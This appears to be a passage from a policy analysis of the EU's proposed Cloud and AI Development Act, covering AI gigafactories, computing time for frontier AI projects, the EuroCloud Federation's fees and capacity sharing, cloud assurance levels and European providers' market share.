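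Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, calls access to computing on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. This supports building gigafactories but does not show that seven modest ones are enough. The plan is easier to defend if its purpose is access. A university or a twenty-person start-up cannot contract for a million chips, and often cannot get even a few thousand at short notice. Public buyers could reserve computing time for such users, whereas a private operator would have little reason to do so if a richer customer were waiting.

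### Why gigafactories would not replace ordinary data centres

The European Commission argues in a single footnote of its impact assessment that AI factories and gigafactories do not make the Act unnecessary, because both focus on high-performance computing and "do not address the need for more decentralised computing capacity". It does not elaborate, but there are practical reasons for the claim.

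Supercomputers usually run jobs from a queue. A research group submits a job, waits until enough chips are free, and collects the results when it finishes. This works well for training a model or running a climate simulation. But hospitals that want software to check scans at any hour, and factories whose robots need immediate answers, need a smaller number of machines that are always on and not too far away. Most of what companies and public offices do in the cloud, such as payroll, email and databases, doesn't need expensive AI chips.

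The footnote is less convincing about gigafactories than about the older supercomputers, because EuroHPC wants gigafactories to run models for customers as well as train them, and a consortium may spread one gigafactory over several sites. Capacity is a stronger argument for ordinary data centres. Even if every gigafactory opens on time, they would supply 750 MW, less than 5% of the roughly 16 GW that the EU would lack in 2035 without new policy.

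EuroHPC would provide a limited amount of computing for users whom the market serves badly, while Articles 10 to 15 would make it easier for private companies to build everything else. The two programmes would compete for the same scarce inputs. A gigafactory with an IT load of 107 MW needs about 128 MW from the grid at a PUE of 1.2, and it joins the same queue for a grid connection as any commercial data centre. Its consortium could build in an acceleration zone, but the first gigafactories will need their permits before the zones exist.

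### Frontier AI priority projects

Under Article 8, the Commission could recognise certain projects as frontier AI priority projects, which would have a claim on public computing time. The proposal defines frontier AI as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art", along with the systems built on them. The Commission would select projects through open calls, and each project would have to:

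- support the third of the Act's grand challenges for research
- be a pioneering project that develops or scales up frontier AI
- involve at least three member states
- receive computing time and other resources that these states pool.

A European digital infrastructure consortium could run the project. The EU created this legal form in 2022 for groups of at least three member states that want to build digital infrastructure together. Any other legal entity eligible for EU funding could also apply. A private AI company would therefore not have to become a public body, but it would need the support of three governments. In recital 34, the Commission mentions cybersecurity as one possible field for such a project.

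Under Article 9, the Union and the member states would have to provide "sufficient" AI computing time for these projects, subject to availability. The Union would have to at least match what the participating states contribute, as far as its own share of EuroHPC time allows. For AI in industry, robotics and public administration, the Union and the member states would only have to "endeavour" to provide enough.

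If France, Italy and Poland pledge 10 million GPU-hours to a project and the Union has only 6 million free, the Union gives all 6 million and the project gets 16 million. The Union does not have to make up the 4 million difference, because Article 9 does not require it to buy more hours or take them from anyone else. Recital 35 expressly protects projects that already have time on the machines.

Under Article 9, the Union "shall at least match" the states' contribution, but under recital 35 it should do so "on a proportional basis". The difference matters when the Union has too few computing hours to match every project in full. If states pledge 10 million hours to one project and 5 million to another, and the Union has 6 million free, a proportional split gives the projects 4 million and 2 million. Under Article 9 alone, the first project to apply could take all 6 million. Parliament and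 the Council should move the proportional rule into Article 9.

EuroHPC largely decides how many hours are "free", because it can leave more for priority projects by giving out less in its regular calls, or leave none by giving out everything. The Union's half of JUPITER is about 105 million GPU-hours a year, so 6 million is less than 6% of its share of one machine. To guarantee time for priority projects, legislators could reserve a fixed share. A fifth of the Union's half of JUPITER would be 21 million hours a year.

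Reserving the 6 million hours in the example would take up enough computing time for 120 grants of 50,000 hours each. Whether one large model is worth more than 120 small projects is a political question. Article 9 favours the large model but gives neither the Commission nor EuroHPC a way to compare the two.

Pooling also has two technical difficulties. One is that GPU-hours differ in how much computing they provide. Leonardo, EuroHPC's machine in Italy, mainly uses older chips that do about a third as many AI calculations per hour as JUPITER's. If Italy pledged 3 million hours on Leonardo and the Union matched them hour for hour on JUPITER, the Union would contribute about three times as much computing. Article 9 does not specify a unit, so a government could take advantage by pledging time on its oldest machine.

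Computing time split across machines in three countries is also less useful for training a model than the same amount of time on one large machine. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data at every step, and the links between countries are far slower than the cables inside a building. Researchers have trained models across distant sites, but mostly much smaller ones. The three governments would probably use one machine for the main training run and the others to prepare data and test the results, so that run might get well under 16 million hours.

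### What 16 million GPU-hours could train

AI developers rarely publish how much computing they use, and the leading ones have mostly stopped doing so. A few older figures still give a sense of scale. Meta reported 31 million GPU-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported only 2.8 million for the training of its V3 model that year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 13 times as many calculations for Grok 4 in 2025 as Meta had for Llama, which would be roughly 400 million hours at Meta's efficiency. The chips in the table are all roughly as fast as JUPITER's, except those in the gigafactory, which would be newer and faster:

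| Use or supply of computing | Million GPU-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 |
| The priority project in the example | 16 |
| Training Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 31 |
| The Union's half of JUPITER for a year | 105 |
| All of JUPITER for a year | 210 |
| Training Grok 4 (2025, estimate) | about 400 |
| One gigafactory for a year | 630 to 840 |

With 16 million hours, a priority project could train five models like DeepSeek-V3 but only half of one like Llama 3.1. Grok 4 probably took about 400 million hours, 25 times as many, and the best models of late 2026 have very likely used more. The project therefore could not train a model at the current frontier in the way that the leading companies do. If the states and the Union contributed equally to reach 400 million hours, each would have to provide 200 million, and the Union's half would take up its entire share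 of JUPITER for almost two years.

DeepSeek's figure is the best argument that a smaller effort can still be worthwhile. V3 was close to the best models of its time, and the proposal's definition of frontier AI includes models that only "approach" the best. But the 2.8 million hours cover only the final training, not the experiments that showed DeepSeek's engineers how to train the model with so little computing time. A European team would have to repeat many of those experiments or hire people who already know the results. A specialised model, such as one that finds weaknesses in software, might be a more realistic goal than a general one. Its developers could start from an existing open model and spend the 16 million hours improving it.

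The gigafactories could change this considerably. If public buyers spent the full €10 billion on computing time at an assumed €3 per GPU-hour, they would get about 3.3 billion hours over several years, and 1% of that would be more than three times the states' pledge in the example. However, it is unclear whether this time would count towards the Union's duty to match, because Article 9 refers only to the Union's share of EuroHPC "access time". That term could cover time that EuroHPC buys from a gigafactory as well as time on machines it owns. Parliament and the Council should clarify this in the text, since it could decide whether the Union has 6 million hours to offer or hundreds of millions.

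Even a gigafactory may not be enough to catch up. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it has only doubled each year since Grok 4, a leading model in 2028 would take about 3.2 billion hours on JUPITER's chips. With chips four times as fast, one gigafactory would need 11 to 15 months to train that model, even if it did nothing else. EuroHPC has promised access to start-ups, universities and public authorities, so it could hardly give one project a whole site for a year.

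### Computing in the national strategies

Article 7 would require each government to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year of the Act's entry into force. The strategy would have to include measures to invest in "high-intensity computing infrastructure", such as AI factories, gigafactories and quantum computers, and to support data-centre capacity more generally. A government that already has a suitable strategy could keep it and fill any gaps. Each government would send its strategy to the Commission within three months of adopting it and assess it at least every three years.

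Governments could comply without spending much. Article 7 sets no minimum amount of money or computing, and the Commission would monitor their strategies but could not reject them. Luxembourg could reasonably plan to buy computing time in a neighbouring country instead of building its own gigafactory, but a government that wanted to do very little could submit almost the same plan.

The strategies would also come too late for the current tender. If the Act entered into force in January 2028, they would be due in January 2029, about two years after EuroHPC plans to choose the gigafactories. They could still help with later work, since consortia are to build the sites in two phases and the chips will need replacing. The delay to Lot 1 shows how planning could help. Governments had supported the gigafactories for more than a year but had still not budgeted the money when bids were due. A multi-year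 budget in each strategy could prevent that, but Article 7 does not require one.

### The EuroCloud Federation

Public bodies also own thousands of ordinary servers, many of which sit idle much of the time. Under Articles 34 to 36, the Commission would set up the EuroCloud Federation to let them share this spare capacity across borders. An online platform would provide a catalogue of available capacity and a system for moving work between members' machines. Membership would be voluntary and open to EU institutions and to public bodies at every level, from ministries to municipalities.

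Suppose Estonia's tax authority has 200 servers that are busy only in spring, when people file their returns, and a Portuguese university hospital needs extra computing in autumn to analyse genetic data. The tax authority would show the Commission that it owns the servers, runs the service itself and has adequate security. It would then list the servers in the catalogue, and the hospital could use them without a public tender. Under Recital 73, the arrangement falls outside procurement law because the two sides are cooperating and nobody makes a profit.

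For the same reason, private companies could not take part. Under recital 71, a member may own its servers through a separate company only if the member has decisive influence over the company, no private investor holds a direct stake in it, and more than 80% of the company's work is for the member. A regional IT company in which a telecoms firm holds 10% would not qualify. A ministry that rents all its computing from a private cloud provider could not share servers, because it owns none, but it could still join and borrow from others.

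The exclusion prevents a private provider from using the federation to win public customers without competing for them. The federation may still hurt European cloud companies a little, because a hospital that borrows servers from a tax authority does not rent them from OVHcloud. The Commission wants public bodies to buy more from European providers, but also to share servers, which would reduce how much they need to buy. It does not estimate which effect would be larger.

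### What membership would cost

Members would pay for the federation through a yearly fee to the Commission. The fee would be about €75,000 at first and fall to around €30,000 once most of the expected members had joined. The Commission gives yearly revenues of around €4.4 million in the early period and €2.6 million later, which implies about 59 members and then about 87. Its year-by-year figures give a more detailed picture:

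| Year | Revenue from fees | Fee per member | Members this implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | €2.94 million | €75,000 | 39 |
| 2030 | €4.41 million | €75,000 | 59 |
| 2031 | €5.88 million | €75,000 | 78 |
| 2032 | €2.57 million | €30,000 | 86 |

The Commission also assumes that the share of possible members that have joined will rise from 40% in the first of these years to 60%, 80% and 100% in the next three. That would mean about 98 members in 2032, each paying about €26,000. Either way, the Commission expects fewer than 100 members, although the EU has tens of thousands of municipalities alone. It presumably has in mind national IT agencies, large ministries and EU institutions, since a small town is unlikely to pay €75,000, or even €30,000, to borrow a few servers.

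The fee starts high because Article 36 gives members only three years to repay what the EU budget spends on setting up the federation. This gives ministries a reason to wait, since one that joins in 2029 pays €225,000 in its first three years, while one that joins in 2032 pays €30,000 a year from the start and gets a fuller catalogue. If many wait, either the early members will have to pay even more or the EU budget will have to cover the difference. Spreading the same costs evenly over 2029 to 2034 would give a flat fee of roughly €45,000 to €48,000 a year and remove most of the advantage of joining late.

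The dates also look optimistic. If the Act applied from early 2029 at the earliest, the Commission would have to adopt the detailed rules, assess applications and collect fees from 39 members that same year. The Commission does say that the current EU budget already covers the major costs, which gives it a head start.

### How much capacity sharing would free

How much of the public sector's 1.5 GW of data-centre capacity the federation could put to use depends on the members' share of it, how much of their equipment is idle, and how much of the idle part they can safely lend:

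usable capacity = public capacity × members' share × idle share × part they can lend

All the percentages here are assumptions:

| Case | Members' share | Idle share | Part they can lend | Usable capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 25% | 23 MW |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 33% | 100 MW |
| High | 100% | 50% | 50% | 375 MW |

The middle case would yield as much capacity as the example site, about 3% of the estimated 2025 shortage of almost 3 GW. The high case would cover an eighth of the shortage.

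The tightest limit is probably how much computing capacity members can lend. An idle server may be reserved for election night or as a backup after a cyberattack, and its owner will want it back at those times. Public offices across Europe also tend to be busy at the same time, because they work similar hours and the EU's mainland spans only three time zones. Sharing therefore best suits jobs that can run at night or wait for a week, such as analysing satellite images. Most of the servers lack AI chips, so they would do little to relieve the shortage of AI computing.

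Sharing would still be very good value if it worked. At €20 million per MW, a new data centre with the 23 MW of the low case would cost about €460 million, whereas running the federation would cost members about €2.6 million a year. Sharing would save money only if the borrowers would otherwise have bought or rented computing. Some would use more computing because it was cheap, which may also be useful, especially for research.

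The harder problem is giving authorities a reason to lend their servers. Under Article 35, the owner may charge only for the costs of sharing, such as separating the borrower's data from its own and managing access. It cannot recover any of what it paid for the servers, and its IT staff take on extra work and the blame if something goes wrong. Recital 73 forbids members to offer anything in exchange, because such a trade might count as a public contract. This appears to rule out a credit system in which an authority that lends 1,000 server-hours in autumn can borrow 1,000 in spring. The members with the most spare capacity would then have the least reason to join, since they would pay the fee and have little need to borrow.

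## Who would own and use the new capacity

The EU could triple its data-centre capacity and still depend on foreign companies for its computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has changed little since. The two largest EU providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have about 2% each.

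Articles 10 to 14 contain no ownership test. An American company could build in an acceleration zone, use the baseline permit and apply for strategic status on the same terms as a European one. A government that reserved plots in its zone for European companies might breach Article 11(2), which would require "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms" for the resources there. The closest provision to a European preference is the strategic-project criterion on chips and servers, which covers the equipment and not the data centre's owner.

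### Owner, tenant and supplier

Several companies share control of a typical data centre, so a rule about who owns the building could miss the company that matters most:

| Layer | Foreign companies active in Europe | What they could do under pressure from their government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building and power supply | Equinix, Digital Realty | End a lease or refuse entry |
| Cloud software and customer accounts | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Hand over data or suspend a customer |
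| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD | Stop selling new chips |

The European company that owns the example site near Frankfurt could rent all 100 MW to Microsoft. Microsoft would then run the servers and software, and it has to obey US law. If Equinix, an American company, rents space to the French provider OVHcloud, the cloud service is European even though the building is American-owned.

The European Commission cites a forecast that the three hyperscalers will account for 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. If they took 65% of the 24.8 GW that tripling capacity would add, they would use about 16 GW and leave less than 9 GW for everybody else. They often sign leases before a building is finished, and smaller European providers get the remaining space on worse terms. Faster permits would mostly help the hyperscalers, because they are currently the companies most ready to build or rent.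 Wade argues that the Commission's proposal does too little about these companies' hold on the European market, and the forecast supports that view.

Colocation operators can reasonably reply that large tenants get data centres built, because an operator with a long lease from Microsoft can borrow against it. If the example site rents 80 MW to Microsoft and 20 MW to smaller firms, those firms may have their space only because a bank lent against Microsoft's lease. A ban on hyperscalers in the zones could therefore leave European providers with less space, at least in the first years.

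### How the Act would steer public buyers

The Commission tries to reduce the dependence through demand instead. A cloud service would need one of four Union assurance levels, which grade how well it is protected from foreign control, before public bodies could normally buy it. An unnamed senior official said in April that the aim was to make sovereignty measurable, not to exclude companies, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says*, reported. The estimates in the table come from the impact assessment, by way of Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*:

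| Level | Proof | Estimated share of public uses | Could an American provider qualify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Self-assessment | 70% | Yes, hyperscalers generally have suitable services |
| 2 | Independent audit | 20% | Possibly, if it shows that no foreign state can interfere |
| 3 | Independent audit | 9% | Very unlikely under current US law |
| 4 | Independent audit | 1% | No |

The shares are rough estimates because the Commission based them on talks with only three public authorities. If they are about right, American companies could compete for 70% of public-sector uses without much difficulty, and for up to 90% if they pass the level 2 audits.

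Each government would have a year from the Act's entry into force to decide which public activities matter for public order, and whether these need level 2, 3 or 4. Level 1 would be enough for everything else. A public body that had to change provider would have at most 12 months. It could also ask for an exception if the cost was disproportionate or no adequate service existed, so a shortage of European capacity would be a legal reason to keep buying from a provider such as Amazon.

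If the Act entered into force in January 2028, the first public bodies would have to move by about January 2030. A European provider that wanted a new data centre ready by then would have to start building in 2027, before it knew the final rules or which level each government would assign to each service.

The other instrument is "European added value", which public buyers would have to reward when they compare bids for innovative cloud and AI services. Recital 67 suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. Suppose a ministry gives the cheapest bid 60 points for price and the others proportionally fewer. Two bids are equally good technically, but the European one gets all 15 added-value points and the American one gets 5. The European provider could charge 20% more than the American one and still tie.

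That is a real advantage, but an American company could reduce it by doing development work in Europe or using European components, because the criteria do not cover who owns the bidder. Article 32 also requires that added value not be "decisive". In a close contest any 10 points decide the result, so a losing bidder could argue in court that the award broke this rule. Parliament and the Council could avoid this by setting the maximum weight in the article and deleting the word "decisive".

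Some critics of American dominance think these measures are too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, Irion and Warso (2026) conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. They object that the Commission describes the problem as one of sovereignty but addresses it with information-security tools, which assess whether a particular service is safe enough for a particular use. Every service a public sector buys could pass that test even if nearly all of them came from three companies.

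### What a 30% market share would take

The impact assessment sets the aim of raising European providers' share to 30% by 2035, Agence Europe reports. In the financial statement attached to the proposal, the Commission writes only that the share should increase. The assessment's scenarios for the share are 10%, 15% and 17%. Since 15% is the baseline, the scenarios probably exclude the Act's effect, but even the highest is far below 30%.

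If the market triples while the European share doubles, European providers have to grow sixfold. With today's market set at 100:

| | Today | 2035 | Growth | Growth per year over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole market | 100 | 300 | 3 times | 11.6% |
| European providers | 15 | 90 | 6 times | 19.6% |
| Other providers | 85 | 210 | 2.5 times | 9.5% |

Even if the Commission reached its aim, foreign providers would gain more than European ones, 125 compared with 75. If the European share stayed at 15% until the Act applied in early 2029, European providers would then have to grow by about 25% a year for six years to reach it.

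The assumption that the market will triple may be cautious. The European Commission cites estimates that the European cloud market was worth around €70 billion in 2022 and will exceed €200 billion in 2028. If it then grew at half that annual rate, it would reach about €377 billion in 2035. A 30% share of that would be €113 billion, almost eleven times what European providers earned in 2022.

Meeting the aim would also require a lot of equipment. If capacity followed market share, European providers would use 11.2 GW of a tripled fleet, up 9.3 GW from 1.9 GW today. If the hyperscalers took 65% of the new capacity, slightly less than 9.3 GW would remain for all other users. Ordinary servers for 9.3 GW would cost about €93 billion at €10 million per MW, even if the providers rented every building. Spread over ten years, that is €9.3 billion a year, or 26 times what OVHcloud invested in its 2025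 financial year.

Public buyers could not bring this about alone. Assume that they make a fifth of all cloud purchases, that their spending is divided among the levels in the same way as their uses, and that European providers keep 15% of whatever the rules do not reserve for them:

| What European providers win | Their share of the whole market |
| --- | --- |
| All purchases at levels 3 and 4 | 16.7% |
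| All purchases at levels 2, 3 and 4 | 20.1% |
| All public purchases | 32% |

In the middle case, the European share among private customers would have to rise from 15% to about 27% to reach the overall aim. The Commission hopes that private companies in regulated industries will copy public buyers. Under Article 31, it could also require companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking to assess their cloud services and reduce the risks, though retailers and games companies would have no such duty.

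European providers' measured market share also depends on which companies count as European. France already accepts joint ventures for sensitive data, and one of them, S3NS, belongs to the French defence company Thales and sells Google's cloud technology. If S3NS counts as European in the statistics, that share could rise quickly while Google still supplied the software.

### Whether location or ownership matters

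Data-centre operators tend to stress location. Their association, EUDCA, wrote before the proposal that operators' facilities "safeguard data sovereignty". This argument has some merit because European inspectors can enter a building in Finland, European courts can give orders to the company that runs it, and its users get quick responses. A foreign owner also can't move the building out of Europe.

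Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can require an American provider to hand over data, wherever it is stored. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without French approval. Customers can encrypt their files and keep the key, but most cloud software has to decrypt data to work with it. Encryption also does not stop a provider from closing an account.

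As an example of such a closure, the Commission cites the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to a service after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft has said that it did not suspend its services to the court itself. A government planning for emergencies still has to consider that a provider could be forced to cut off service.

Ownership can also change. The Commission cites a plan by the American IT company Kyndryl to buy Solvinity, a Dutch provider that supports the system that 16.5 million people use to log in to government services. Under Article 23, a cloud provider with an assurance level would have to report such a change, but the owner of a data centre with strategic status would not. A European developer could therefore win that status and sell the site to an American fund a year later without reporting the sale.

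Whether a data centre's location or its ownership matters more depends on the use. For a video game or a public library's catalogue, a location in the EU is enough, and many users would accept one in Virginia. For police files or the control of a power grid, the owner and the law that binds it matter at least as much as the location. The four levels reflect this distinction fairly well. There is little reason for a building permit to depend on who will use the servers, so it matters less that Articles 10 to 14 do not reflect it.

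### Whether European companies could fill the space

European cloud providers say they could grow if they had customers. In an open letter in March 2025, nearly 100 companies and associations, including OVHcloud and Airbus, asked the Commission to create a fund to invest in European technology and to require public bodies to buy it. They argued that companies will invest once they can expect enough demand. American history supports this argument, since large government contracts helped the hyperscalers early on.

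The European Commission finds that European providers match the quality of the hyperscalers' core services, such as storage and virtual computers, and some studies find that the European providers charge much less. But OVHcloud and Scaleway, another French provider, each offer around 80 services, compared with about 200 from Amazon. The gaps are largest in ready-made AI tools and data analysis. Customers can combine several European providers, but they then have to make the systems work together, and many would rather pay more to a single supplier.

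Leaving a hyperscaler is also expensive because customers have trained their staff on its tools and written software that runs only on its cloud. The hyperscalers also offer start-ups free credits, worth up to $100,000 from Amazon and up to $150,000 from Microsoft, so a start-up may already be tied to a provider by the time it has money to spend. The Data Act, an EU law that has applied since September 2025, makes switching easier and limits the fees for it, but customers who switch still have to retrain their engineers.

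The Commission also blames the providers. Many became partners or resellers of the American companies instead of pooling their resources the way Europe's telecoms industry did with the GSM standard for mobile phones. A group of European companies admitted in a 2021 roadmap that they were "fragmented into local realms" and each too small to compete.

Money is less of an obstacle than OVHcloud's budget suggests, because other European companies have plenty to invest. In November 2025 the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, announced an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau in eastern Germany. That is slightly more than Google promised around the same time for Belgium and Germany together. A few more investors like Schwarz could considerably change the market for data-centre space. They would still have to persuade customers to leave the software they know, which will probably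 take longer than building the data centres.

### Whether the rules would deter investment

The trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, wants the new capacity without the limits on choice, a position it summed up in the subtitle of *Making the Cloud and AI Development Act work* (2026), "Expanding capacity, preserving choice". In its consultation response, CCIA Europe (2025) asked for faster permits, better zoning rules and an open market. The Commission largely granted the first two in Articles 10 to 13. The association objects to the sovereignty rules, which Peters (2026) criticises on its behalf in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*.

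The worry about fragmentation has some basis in the proposal. Each government would assess its own risks, so Germany could put hospital records at level 2 while France put them at level 3, and a provider might need different services for the two countries. The Commission could correct a government's choice, but only after reviewing it. The Commission would also have to review the criteria for the levels at least every 18 months. A data centre with a 20-year life would go through at least 13 of these reviews, and any of them could lead to new criteria that exclude the tenant it was built for.

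The charge of discrimination is harder to assess. World Trade Organization rules on public purchasing allow exceptions to protect public order, and the Commission relies on one of these. That exception would be easy to justify for defence and police data, but harder for a large share of ordinary office work. The Commission seems to have drafted the levels with this limit in mind, since it expects 70% of public uses to need only level 1.

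Hyperscalers have so far continued to invest in Europe:

- **Amazon** announced €15.7 billion for Aragón in Spain in 2024, on top of the €7.8 billion for its sovereign cloud in Germany.
- **Google** announced €5 billion for Belgium and €5.5 billion for Germany in late 2025.
- **Microsoft** said in April 2025 that it would expand its European data-centre capacity by 40% within two years.

The Amazon and Google sums total €34 billion. At €20 million to €40 million per MW, that would pay for 0.85 to 1.7 GW, or 3% to 7% of what tripling requires. The real figure is lower, because some of the money is for running costs and Amazon's budget for the sovereign cloud runs until 2040.

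These companies knew that the EU was planning sovereignty rules when they made the later announcements. France has had strict national rules for sensitive public data since 2022, and Microsoft still promised €4 billion for data centres and AI there in 2024. Microsoft might have promised more without those rules, but most hyperscaler revenue comes from private customers, who could still choose any provider under the Act. The price of electricity and the wait for a grid connection probably affect hyperscalers' plans much more than sovereignty rules do.

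Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026) makes the broader complaint that tripling capacity in five to seven years is impossible without "intrusive market engineering". This complaint fits the purchasing rules better than Articles 10 to 14, which do not require anyone to build, rent or buy anything.

The German digital association Bitkom takes a middle position in *Cloud AI Development Act*. It welcomes the proposal and asks for objective criteria and openness to trusted partners, without diluting the framework. Article 18 already provides for such partners at level 3, where the Commission could admit providers from a country that protects data adequately, cannot force them to cut off service and opens its own market to European providers. Japan or Switzerland might qualify, but the US would first have to change its laws.

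### Imported chips

European-owned data centres would still depend on foreign hardware. Tripling capacity with an even mix of ordinary and AI equipment would cost €744 billion, two-thirds of it for servers. Much of the server money would go to American chip designers and the factories in Taiwan that make their chips, whether Schwarz or Google owned the data centre.

As with the gigafactories, US export limits would cause problems mainly when chips need replacing. If servers last five years, operators of a tripled data-centre fleet would have to replace roughly 7.5 GW of equipment every year.

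Europe has few substitutes. The French company SiPearl has designed a general-purpose processor for the JUPITER supercomputer, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it, and JUPITER's AI work runs on Nvidia chips. TSMC is building a factory in Dresden with European partners, but it will make less advanced chips, mainly for cars and industry. The Commission would support European processors through its research programme and the strategic-project criterion, but neither is likely to produce a rival to Nvidia by 2035. The EU has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

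The assurance levels would also not cover dependence on foreign AI models. Under recital 10, a service that provides access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but the model itself does not. A ministry could therefore run an American or Chinese model on a level 4 cloud. The risk is lower if the ministry has its own copy, because the developer can't switch that off. However, the most capable models are mostly available only through their developers or the hyperscalers.

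### Amendments on ownership

The dispute in the Council is over which cloud providers should count as sovereign. Wade writes that the Irish presidency's draft would make it easier for large American companies to qualify, as industry lobbyists had asked. More than 70 academics had called on Ireland to step aside from some digital files because they doubted its impartiality. According to Euronews, the members of Parliament behind the November report instead want to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. An easier test would give public buyers more choice and lower prices, but it would also remove much of the extra demand that European providers are counting on.

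An ownership test for the zones themselves would be difficult to justify under the EU treaties, which treat a company founded under Irish or German law as European even if its parent is American. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for stopping a Hungarian company with a parent in Bermuda from buying a gravel quarry. Governments may restrict ownership only where there is a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A restriction might meet that standard for computing that serves hospitals or the army, but probably not for an ordinary data centre.

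Such a test would be easier to add to strategic status, because that status is meant to help projects get public money. The Act already borrows its definition of "control" from the law on the European Defence Fund. That fund generally excludes companies controlled by non-associated countries, unless the member state where they are based approves security guarantees. Parliament and the Council could apply the same rule to strategic projects and require owners to report a sale. American companies could still build in the zones with the faster permits, but they would no longer compete with smaller European providers for subsidies.
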